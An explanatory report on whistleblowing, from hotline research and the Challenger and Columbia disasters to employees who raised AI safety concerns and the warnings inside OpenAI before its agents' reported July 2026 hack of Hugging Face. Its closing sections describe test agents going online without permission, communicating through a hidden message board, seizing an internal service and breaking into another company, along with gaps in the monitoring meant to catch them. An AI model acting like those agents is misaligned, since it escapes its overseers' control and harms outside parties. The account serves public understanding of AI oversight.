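Many executives see internal complaints as bad news. According to NAVEX's *Whistleblowers Are a Sign of Healthy Companies*, some leadership teams aim for zero reports, which they could achieve just by not telling staff that the reporting system exists.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies. They found that companies with more reports later had fewer material lawsuits and lower government fines. *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, their 2018 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives effect sizes from an earlier draft. They compared companies one standard deviation apart in their use of internal reporting systems, roughly the gap between an average company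 and one in the top sixth. Over the following year, the heavier user had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 8.9% less in settlements. Over three years, the differences grew to 6.9% and 20.4%.

Internal reports might well prevent lawsuits, because managers who hear of a problem early can fix it before anyone sues. But the companies that used their reporting systems most were also older and more profitable, and companies with weaker governance used them less. Firms with many reports may therefore be better run, and well-run firms would probably face fewer lawsuits even if nobody used the hotline. Stubben and Welch controlled for related variables, but they could not control for everything that makes managers competent. Companies with worse problems may also receive more reports, but that would tie reports to more lawsuits, and Stubben and Welch found fewer.

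A stronger test would use something companies do not choose, such as whistleblower laws. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes research by Lee which found that becoming subject to US state laws that reward whistleblowers reduced companies' probability of accounting fraud by 7%. Good management is less likely to explain this result, but the result concerns the threat of reports to the government rather than the effect of a hotline.

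The hotline data also provide little evidence about technical dangers. More than half of the reports concerned personnel matters such as harassment and discrimination, and about 8% concerned workplace safety. NAVEX, which supplied the data, sells reporting systems. The study measured outcomes for companies, so it doesn't show what happened to the people who reported.

### Challenger: overruled the night before

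Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Pairs of rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments. After a cold launch in January 1985, Boisjoly examined the recovered boosters and saw that hot gas had blown past one of the main seals. He came to suspect that cold made the rubber too stiff to seal in time. Boisjoly was not the first to worry about the joint. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had objected to its design in the late 1970s.

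In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, that a failed joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". Thiokol set up a small team to fix the seals, but its members soon complained that they could not get the people and materials they needed. The company had accepted the warning but gave it too little priority, and shuttle flights continued.

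On the evening of 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol held a conference call with NASA. Temperatures well below freezing were forecast for that night. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson presented their evidence, and Lund recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. NASA managers disputed the reasoning. Gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so the link with cold was far from clear. Boisjoly could not say how much the risk would rise, and later testified that he had no data to quantify it and knew only that the cold was "away from goodness".

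Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and Thompson argued their case again, until a senior executive, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason polled only the four managers present, and they agreed to launch. When the call resumed and NASA asked for comments, none of the engineers in Utah objected. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, so a vice-president in Utah signed it.

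The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that Marshall's managers did not tell the NASA officials who made the final launch decision that night that Thiokol had originally objected. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Boisjoly's worst treatment came after he testified to the commission. Colleagues shunned him, he went on sick leave within months, and he never returned to the company. Thiokol took away McDonald's duties after he testified, but put him in charge of redesigning the joint when members of Congress objected. Both men had argued with their managers before the accident and kept their positions, which suggests the company punished them for telling outsiders about the argument.

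### Columbia: an email never sent

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. NASA staff saw it on film the next day. Rodney Rocha, an engineer who helped lead the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager on 19 January to ask whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing, but he got no reply.

Two days later, the team agreed that it needed pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US military could try to take. Rocha emailed Paul Shack, a manager in his engineering department, asking whether NASA could "beg" for outside help. Other staff had already asked for images by different routes, and one request had reached the Defense Department. On 22 January Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, tried to find out who had a formal requirement for the pictures. She did not ask Rocha's team, and when she found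 nobody, she ended the effort.

When Rocha heard about the decision, he wrote an email calling it "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to colleagues but never sent it. He told investigators he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command. On 24 January a manager told Ham's team that the damage posed no danger to the flight, but left out most of the engineers' uncertainty. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

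Rocha's first question went no further than a manager's inbox, and Ham's decision ended the request for pictures. He did not pass his strongest objection on to managers. NASA never dismissed or demoted him, so this warning failed without any retaliation. The pictures might have saved the crew. The accident board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

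### What carries over to AI

Fraud is the weakest comparison, because it has a legal definition and many AI risks do not. An engineer who thinks a model deceives its testers too often may find that no one has agreed on an acceptable rate. The 82% from the fraud cases and the 46% from the surveys are therefore poor estimates of what an AI employee should expect. AI specialists may find new jobs more easily than a branch manager who exposed a healthcare company, but there are only a few frontier AI companies, and their managers can discuss former employees with each other.

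The shuttle cases are closer to the AI case, because the engineers were predicting a harm from incomplete data. They did have written standards to appeal to, which said that the O-rings should not erode and that foam should not hit the orbiter. But both had happened on earlier flights that landed safely, and managers had come to see them as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "the normalization of deviance" in her study of Challenger. Written standards did not prevent it, and an AI company without them could come to accept warning signs even more easily, since each uneventful release makes the last odd test result look harmless.

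AI engineers have one advantage over Boisjoly, who could not launch a shuttle repeatedly in cold weather to see how often it failed. If they have the time and access, they can often run a model through the same test hundreds of times, and may be able to replace a hunch with a failure rate before anyone has to make a decision.

Both shuttle cases are famous because disaster followed. Few people have studied the engineers who objected to launches that went well, so the two cases cannot show how often a lone objector is right or how often managers should give way. They are better evidence of how a warning fails inside an organisation full of competent people.

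On both occasions, managers expected the engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when the normal rule was to prove that it was safe. This was close to impossible for Rocha, because he needed pictures to show that the wing had a dangerous hole, and managers wanted evidence of danger before they would ask for pictures. An AI engineer who asks for two more weeks of testing can face the same problem if the only acceptable reason for a delay is a result that the extra testing would produce.

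## What happened to employees who raised AI concerns early?

Nobody has examined an AI case as thoroughly as the presidential commission examined the Challenger accident, when it questioned engineers and managers in public and published its findings. Outsiders usually have only the employee's account, a short statement from the company and any documents that reached the press. In several cases it is still unclear why the employee lost their job, or whether they were the first to raise the risk.

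### A search engine and a research paper at Google

In August 2018, The Intercept reported that Google was secretly building Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, spent about a month seeking an explanation inside the company, according to AIWI. He then resigned and took his objections to the US Senate. Google called the project exploratory and later dropped it. Someone else had leaked the plans before Poulson raised his concerns, and about 1,400 colleagues signed a protest letter while he was still asking questions. He stood out because he resigned over the project and said so under his own name.

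Timnit Gebru's dispute with Google began with a paper on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, wrote it in 2020 with several colleagues and the linguist Emily Bender. They warned that training the models used a great deal of energy, that the models absorbed prejudice from text nobody had checked, and that readers would mistake fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

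Gebru had her manager's approval for the paper. In November, a vice-president told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru asked who had reviewed the paper and what exactly they had said, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, they could agree on a leaving date. She also emailed an internal group for women and their allies, criticising Google's record on diversity and suggesting that members stop working on diversity programmes that changed nothing. Google replied that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and that the email to the group was not what it expected of a manager. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

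Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI division, told staff that the paper had gone to internal review one day before the conference deadline, when the rules required two weeks. He also said it left out research on more efficient models and on ways to reduce bias. Gebru's supporters answered that, by Google's own records, nearly half of its papers went to review with a day's notice or less. If so, the late submission is a poor explanation for blocking this one. Dean's criticism of the content is harder to dismiss, since specialists can disagree about which studies a survey should cover. However, the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and it came out in March 2021.

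Google and Gebru agree on most of what happened but disagree over what to call it. Gebru offered to leave if certain conditions were not met, which is not quite a resignation, but it allowed Google to end her employment without calling it a dismissal. It is also unclear which of her actions mattered most. Within a few days, she had challenged the order about the paper and criticised the company's treatment of minority staff, and Google cited only the criticism.

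Gebru was probably not the first to raise the risks she described. In 2019, researchers at the University of Massachusetts had published estimates of the energy needed to train language models, and much of her paper reviewed existing work. Finding such problems was also her team's job. The conflict began when she refused to withdraw the paper without an explanation.

Supporting Gebru was risky too. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the team and co-wrote the paper, searched her own work emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. About 7,000 people signed an open letter supporting Gebru, which was presumably much safer than gathering evidence. Gebru later founded an independent research institute.

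### Files from Facebook and Tesla

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to *The Wall Street Journal*, the SEC and Congress before identifying herself publicly in October 2021. The documents included Facebook's research on how Instagram affected teenagers and how its ranking algorithm rewarded angry posts. Facebook said she had misrepresented the research and had not worked on the subjects she discussed.

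Facebook's researchers had found the problems and circulated written reports about them inside the company. Haugen copied those reports, so the researchers who wrote them were probably the first to raise concerns. She was the first to give outsiders such a large collection of evidence, and she had resigned before the documents became public.

Lukasz Krupski, a service technician for Tesla in Norway, began raising safety concerns after helping prevent an accident at work. AIWI reports that Tesla then put him under surveillance and imposed sanctions. He later gave the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* a large set of internal files, including thousands of customer complaints about cars braking or accelerating unexpectedly. A Tesla lawyer told the paper that the source was probably a "disgruntled former employee" who had abused his access.

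Krupski may have been the first to report the dangers in his workplace, but customers had complained about the cars long before he found their complaints. He brought two legal cases against Tesla and won both, for about £10,000 in total. He was still unemployed when AIWI published its collection.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, tested image generators in his own time, outside his job. In late 2023 he thought he had found a way around the safety filters of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. He reported it to Microsoft on 1 December, and the company told him to report it to OpenAI. When OpenAI did not reply, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw the model. Jones says Microsoft's lawyers demanded through his manager that he delete the letter, and that he did so but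 never learned why.

In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington State. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. By then he had broadened his complaint to say that ordinary requests could produce disturbing pictures. He said a phrase about abortion rights could produce demons about to eat an infant, and one about car accidents could produce sexualised women. He asked Microsoft to take the tool offline until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop describing it as suitable for all ages.

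Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated Jones's December report and found that his technique did not bypass their filters. OpenAI said it had received the report on 1 December and looked into it immediately. By this account OpenAI did not ignore Jones, though a company can investigate a report thoroughly without telling the person who made it. Microsoft also encouraged Jones to use its internal reporting channels, which implied that he had not used them properly. Jones said he had spent three months urging the company to act.

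The companies' answer does not address Jones's later complaint. If an ordinary request produces a violent picture, the filter either was not designed to stop it or failed to, so the user has no need to bypass anything. He could therefore have been right about the product in March even if he was wrong about the technical flaw in December. The pictures were also much easier for outsiders to judge, because a journalist could type in the same words and see the results.

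Jones may have been the first to report the December technique, but someone else had noticed the violent pictures before him. That same month, a columnist at *The Washington Post* described a Canadian artist who had spent weeks trying to get Microsoft to take similar images seriously. Jones maintained that Microsoft had known about such problems before he wrote his letters.

Microsoft updated some of the tool's safety features but never took it off the market. Jones kept his job, the mildest outcome of these cases, even though he had gone to Congress, a regulator and the press. Any customer could see the fault he described, and he revealed no trade secrets to prove it. Firing him during a public argument about violent images would also have drawn a lot of attention to Microsoft. But nobody outside the company knows how it weighed these factors.

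### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which sought ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, particularly Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. He told his story on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June 2024, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarised it soon afterwards in *OpenAI #8*.

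Mowshowitz wrote in his summary that OpenAI failed to respond to the memo. But Aschenbrenner said in the interview that he had shown it to colleagues and a few senior people, and that most of them had found it helpful. After a serious security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board. Human resources then gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

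OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. The Information's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* cited a person with knowledge of the dismissals but did not identify what had leaked. Aschenbrenner says it was a brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers for comments about six months earlier, after removing anything confidential. According to him, the company objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) by 2027 or 2028, which he thought was already public. OpenAI also accused him of being unforthcoming, because he could not remember who he had sent the document to, and objected to how he had discussed policy with outsiders. He says such discussions were normal at the company and that several dozen former colleagues agreed.

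Mowshowitz concluded that, if Aschenbrenner's account was true and complete, the leak was at best a pretext. He openly sympathized with Aschenbrenner and had seen no denial from OpenAI when he wrote.

OpenAI responded a month later, when a spokeswoman told *The New York Times* that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised but that "this did not lead to his separation". She disputed his description of OpenAI's security and said the company had dealt with the incident and told the board about it before he joined. The newspaper had reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. But Aschenbrenner says the incident happened after he wrote his memo, when he was already an employee. Either the two sides mean different incidents or one of them has the order wrong.

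The most important evidence is Aschenbrenner's claim that, when OpenAI dismissed him, he was told he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo. If someone at OpenAI did say this, the memo contributed to his dismissal, even if the company sincerely believed he had leaked. OpenAI could have treated the memo as a first offence and the leak as a second. Nobody else has confirmed the remark, and OpenAI's statement contradicts it.

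Being on the losing side of a leadership fight could have hurt Aschenbrenner as much as the memo did. In November 2023, when the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter telling the directors to resign. Aschenbrenner refused to sign, although he says he agreed that they should go. He was also an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in removing Altman. Aschenbrenner says the company asked him about the superalignment team's loyalty before dismissing him.

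OpenAI dismissed a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time and for the same alleged offence. He is not known to have written any memo, which makes it somewhat more likely that leaks were OpenAI's real concern. However, the evidence against him is not public either, and he too had spent time on the safety team.

Aschenbrenner is the first OpenAI employee known to have taken a written warning about theft of the company's technology to the board, though he was probably not the first there to worry about it. After the company told staff about the hack in April 2023, some employees feared that China could steal its technology. OpenAI dismissed him shortly before nearly $1 million of his equity was due to vest. He says he turned down an offer to keep the equity in return for signing the company's exit documents. By 2025 he was running an investment fund with more than $1.5 billion.

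### Devin Kim and xAI

Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI contains the most detailed account of an employee raising AI concerns within a company, but almost all of the account comes from Kim. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, filed *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) in a California court on 9 June. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, is a defendant because it bought xAI in February 2026.

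Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, and built the platform that staff used to collect training data and evaluate models. Before accepting the job, he asked to speak to Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, about the company's approach to risk. In December 2024 he was promoted to lead research tools, reporting to Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder. Kim says he then complained to Hendrycks and Ba that safety had too few people and resources. The following month he warned them that Grok, the company's chatbot, could give people usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons.

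Kim alleges that Ba was unreceptive, called AI safety useless and said that "AI will kill us all anyway". In July 2025 Kim turned to Keiran Paster, who led a research team, and proposed tougher tests for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. Paster had already approved a study of racial and political bias in Grok, which Kim was running with Hendrycks.

On 8 July 2025, Grok began praising Hitler on the social network X and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed faulty code. Kim blames clumsy instructions that the company had added to stop the model sounding "woke", and says he had already told Ba that Grok was biased. The episode made his general concern look justified, but it does not show that following his advice would have prevented the outburst. He had found that Grok treated racial groups differently, whereas he attributes the outburst to instructions added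 to counter a different supposed bias.

Kim moved to the safety team full-time that month. In August he sent the legal department a written report on discrimination in the model, with a copy to Ba, and presented his findings to the department's head. He later presented them to Musk. On Friday 12 September he gave Musk a progress report. Kim says Musk complained that Ba could not name a single rubric that xAI used to evaluate its models.

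Ba dismissed Kim the following Monday, saying the safety project was "not working out". Kim and Hendrycks had been due to demonstrate their work to the company's leaders that week. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal, but Ba had Kim end the call. Kim wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no answer. Kim says most of the safety team later left.

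The short interval of three days supports Kim's case, because a supervisor who has just been embarrassed in front of the owner has a motive to remove the person who embarrassed him. But the motive could be personal rather than a wish to stop warnings about bioweapons. Kim also claims that xAI fired him partly to keep his equity from vesting. All three motives could have played a part.

One part of the complaint is weaker than it first appears. According to its introduction, Ba made and withdrew a series of false accusations in the dismissal meeting, but the detailed account of the meeting includes only the remark about the project. The claim that Ba kept changing his reasons comes from Hendrycks, who told Kim about a conversation he had with Ba later that evening. Hendrycks would therefore be an important witness, but a lawyer for xAI would point out that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety,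 the nonprofit that made Kim its president in June 2026.

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately comment when Kim sued, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The suit came three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public for the first time. That was an awkward moment for the company and may have been chosen for that reason, but it has no bearing on whether the allegations are true.

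The company had another chance to answer on 16 October 2026, at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX testifies at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* (2026) reported that SpaceX had missed an earlier hearing and came to this one only after the council subpoenaed it. Kim testified that three of xAI's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Gabriela Castillo Madrid, who handles government relations for the company, said under oath that she knew nothing about Kim's dismissal or allegations.

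*xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying. Menin offered no proof, though it would be odd for a company to send someone to an AI safety hearing without telling her about a well-publicised lawsuit on the subject. Kim also told the council that the company had pressed him to bypass safety features. This goes further than his complaint, which describes Ba rejecting safeguards but not ordering Kim to bypass them.

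Coverage of the hearing mentioned no ruling in the suit and no explanation from xAI for dismissing Kim. The allegations are therefore untested, and the company has largely not answered them publicly.

Kim may not have been the first to raise every risk he describes. He says Hendrycks and others gave Ba similar warnings, and Hendrycks was advising xAI on safety before Kim arrived. Kim's best claim to being first is on Grok's racial bias, which he and Hendrycks measured themselves. Neither his allies nor a hearing with the owner protected him, because his supervisor could still dismiss him.

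### Ryan Beiermeister and OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow verified adults to have erotic conversations. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice-president for product policy, opposed the plan, known as adult mode. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, she told colleagues that it could harm users, that the company's defences against child-exploitation material were not good enough, and that OpenAI could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content.

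OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January 2026, after she had been on leave. The *Journal* reported in February that the company had accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company".

Both sides' central claims could be true. OpenAI could have believed a false complaint and dismissed her for it, with her opposition to adult mode playing no part. It could also have used a real complaint as an excuse to remove a critic. To choose between these explanations, an outsider would need to know who made the discrimination complaint and when, what the investigators found, and how OpenAI had treated other senior staff accused of the same thing. Her dismissal after opposing the product is weak evidence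 of retaliation by itself, because a head of product policy often objects to plans.

Beiermeister's case is also not a clear example of an employee raising a concern first. Altman had announced the plan publicly, so anyone could object to it. The *Journal* reported that members of an expert council advising OpenAI on users' wellbeing had urged the company to reconsider. Beiermeister may have been the first to tell senior managers that the protections for children were inadequate, but no public evidence shows that she was. Unlike Jones, she is not known to have taken her objection outside the company before her dismissal.

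### What can a collection of 22 cases show?

AIWI's collection is the largest attempt to find patterns among employees who raised AI concerns. The nonprofit chose the cases from more than 70 it reviewed. The six named cases are those of Gebru, Jones, Poulson, Haugen, Krupski and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI without signing its exit contract. The other 16 people or groups spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026.

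AIWI reports that all six named people tried internal channels first. That agrees with the SEC's finding about its award winners, and with what Poulson and Jones are known to have done. But the claim does not quite match AIWI's own entry for Kokotajlo, which leaves out his conversation with Altman. The choice of cases may also have influenced the finding. AIWI supports whistleblowers, and an employee who went to a manager before going public makes a more sympathetic example than one who went straight to a newspaper. Its researchers may have chosen the cases for other reasons, such as the amount of public information, but they do not explain why they left out most of the cases they reviewed.

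Three of the six employees founded organisations that work to hold AI companies to account, one is still with the same employer, and one won in court but cannot find work. AIWI found that half of the six had legal support, and thinks the true share is higher because people do not always disclose it. One undisclosed case would raise the share from 50% to 67%.

AIWI concludes that in every anonymous case, internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem. This is a strong claim to make from press reports. If an anonymous source says that a reporting line did not work, the company might reply that nobody used it. AIWI invited the named individuals to comment on their entries but did not ask any of the companies, so any mistakes are more likely to favour the employees.

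OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five. Those two companies may have worse problems than their rivals or treat internal critics worse, but it may also be that journalists cover them more closely or that their staff know more reporters. AIWI does not give the number of employees at each company, so readers cannot calculate a rate. Several stories may also come from the same few people. AIWI reports that xAI's safety organisation had two or three members for most of 2025, which closely matches Kim's testimony, but Kim or a colleague could have been the source for both.

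The anonymous cases also differ from one another. One concerns the Pentagon's demand that Anthropic drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Engineers were worried, but Anthropic refused the demand, so they were not warning about something their employer wanted to do. Another concerns slow progress on Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, which matters more to investors than to people worried about dangerous models. In a third, more than 30 current and former xAI workers said that Grok had produced child sexual abuse material when users asked for it. With so many witnesses, outsiders cannot tell who spoke first.

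The best-supported cases are those with documents. In August 2025 journalists published parts of a 200-page set of internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Readers could therefore know that the rules had existed without trusting an unnamed employee or AIWI's summary. The report that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations from months to days depends much more on what insiders told a reporter.

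AIWI also listed people for disclosing something, whether or not they were the first to raise it. Most of those named were passing on, confirming or adding to what others had already found. The person who first raised the problem with a manager may be missing from the entry, or may be one of the unnamed researchers in Haugen's documents.

The choice of cases affects how dangerous speaking up appears. Poulson, Haugen and Kokotajlo resigned, and Jones kept his job. AIWI's six cases don't include Aschenbrenner, Kim and Beiermeister, whose employers dismissed them, and OpenAI dismissed three more researchers in autumn 2026. Adding these dismissals would make the outcomes look much worse, although concerns that companies settled quietly would still be missing.

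## Were there warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face hack?

OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face in July 2026. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), *The New York Times* reported the exchange, and 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives cited it in a letter to OpenAI on 29 October.

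If the account is accurate, the two employees come close to the definition of a first mover. Their concern was specific enough to check, because a manager can find out which tests have a monitor running. They also took it to people with the power to slow the tests down. But the lawmakers were summarising a newspaper's account of a private conversation. Their summary doesn't show whether the two employees spoke together or separately, whether they put anything in writing, or whether a colleague had raised the same problem before them. An email or a meeting note from the time would be much better evidence.

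The executives reportedly did not dispute that the monitoring was inadequate, but gave a reason for going ahead anyway. Similarly, Morton Thiokol accepted Boisjoly's warning about the O-rings and then gave it too little priority. The executives might remember the conversation differently, though, or they might have meant that better monitoring was coming but the tests could not wait for it.

### Do OpenAI's documents support the warning?

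OpenAI confirmed part of the two employees' reported complaints in its technical report on the hack, published on 26 August. The models in the tests ran without the automatic review system that checks agents' actions in the company's products. OpenAI later ran that system on records of the hack and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

The company had a reason to remove some safeguards, because the tests measured how well a model could hack and a filter that blocked hacking would have made the results inaccurate. But a monitor that only alerts staff does not lower a model's score, so the need for accurate results poorly explains the weak monitoring.

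On 29 October, the date of the lawmakers' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the events with its new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This is the best evidence that acting on the employees' warning could have made a difference. But by then OpenAI had studied the hack for three months and knew what to look for, so monitors built in the spring might have done worse.

The warning is also less closely tied to this particular hack than it first appears. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype, and OpenAI began the relevant training in May or June, so employees who complained months before July may well have had earlier models in mind. OpenAI also never intended to release the prototype, so a release schedule would not easily explain rushed testing. The employees' warning seems to have been about how OpenAI tested models in general, so it could still prove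 right about a model they had never seen.

Lawmakers had asked about monitoring before they raised the employees' warning. In a letter of 10 August, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, asked whether OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). OpenAI replied on 31 August, referring the lawmakers to its presentation at a security conference, its blog post, its technical reports and outside research, according to a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). Casar called the reply insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he had requested (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

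In October the lawmakers added that OpenAI's August reply had not mentioned the two employees' warnings. The omission is suggestive, but the August question about monitoring concerned the testing system, and OpenAI could have answered it fully without discussing who had complained.

### Signals that stopped partway up

OpenAI also had warning signs from the models' behaviour. The team that noticed unauthorised internet access in late May also saw an agent using an improvised message board to communicate with other agents. Staff traced the alert of 27 June to agents using the message board, but let a test continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded a shared internal service, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI shut the service down, made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

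According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders in charge of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. But the staff who investigated the June alert had identified the message board eight days earlier, and another team had seen it in May.

This could have happened without anyone suppressing a warning. Agents often cheat on tests, and OpenAI wrote that they mostly do so by finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. In May, an agent that went online without permission would have looked more ordinary than it does now. The staff on call in June had to decide whether to stop one test, and they may not have known what the other team had seen. Still, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

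The two employees reportedly raised a general concern about monitoring with executives. The team in May had a specific example of agents breaking their restrictions, but it had not reached the leaders who needed it in July. An executive who received both warnings would have found either one harder to set aside, because the example showed what weak monitoring could miss. It is unclear whether the people involved knew about each other's concerns.

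Outside investigators had little chance to examine these warnings. OpenAI let two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the hack. But it asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, after all of the warnings had been given, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's own report concentrated on technical lessons. The company said it was separately reviewing how it responds when models misbehave in training and testing, and that review would be the natural place to establish what employees told executives and when.

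### Three dismissals in the autumn

About ten weeks after disclosing its part in the hack, OpenAI fired three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three were on teams working on AI safety or on making models follow human intentions, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

The public record does not show that any of the dismissed researchers gave the warning about weak monitoring months before the hack. Two employees gave that warning, and two of the dismissed researchers, Balesni and Korbak, later worked on the investigation of the hack. The two groups are easy to confuse, partly because lawmakers discussed both matters in one letter.

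Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their review. He wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was firing him "because of the way I communicated with METR". By his account, the company did not say what he had done wrong or when, gave no other reason and put nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). His role explains why he was in contact with METR, but it does not show that he stayed within the limits OpenAI had set. A company could reasonably object if its contact handed over more than the company had agreed to share.

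Balesni also worked on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models open to monitoring. He says that in his exit call the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. In their letter, the three said he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them, so the dispute is probably about whether the edited materials were still confidential.

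Leopold Aschenbrenner had given a similar defence two years earlier, saying he had removed anything confidential from the document he sent to outside researchers. The resemblance could mean that OpenAI repeatedly uses leaks as an excuse to remove critics, or equally that it enforces a strict rule against employees deciding for themselves what is safe to share.

Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to her, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and could not get the IT department to remove that access when she no longer needed it. Her account explains why she was able to open the inbox but leaves open whether she did so after she had stopped needing to.

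Wang also coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up, and the staff letter of July 2026 used the word. It seems unlikely that OpenAI dismissed her simply for that idea, because its chief scientist had signed the letter and the company wrote in August of "pacing capabilities when needed". But managers can accept an idea in general and still resent an employee who presses them to apply it to a particular model.

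On 8 October the three researchers published a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight groups, including its Safety and Security Committee, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports. They urged the company to keep working with outside evaluators, to preserve people's ability to monitor what models do, and to let its safety researchers talk openly with researchers elsewhere. They also warned that the way OpenAI had discussed the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". This would be a chilling effect, in which employees stay silent because they have seen what happened to someone else. The three had already left the company, so they presumably learned of this fear from people still there, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

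### What OpenAI says happened

OpenAI first told *The Wall Street Journal* that the researchers had broken its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information", according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). On 9 October, the day after the letter appeared, OpenAI wrote on X that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies". It described a serious breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that their mishandling of information went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

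These statements agree with the researchers' accounts more than the public quarrel suggests. The word "accessing" and the claim that the problem went beyond outside evaluators both fit the accusation Wang describes. Korbak and Balesni both say the company complained about their contact with outside groups. The two sides disagree about whether any of this conduct broke a rule and whether it was the real reason for the firings. Balesni called the firings "pretextual", meaning the stated reason hid the real one.

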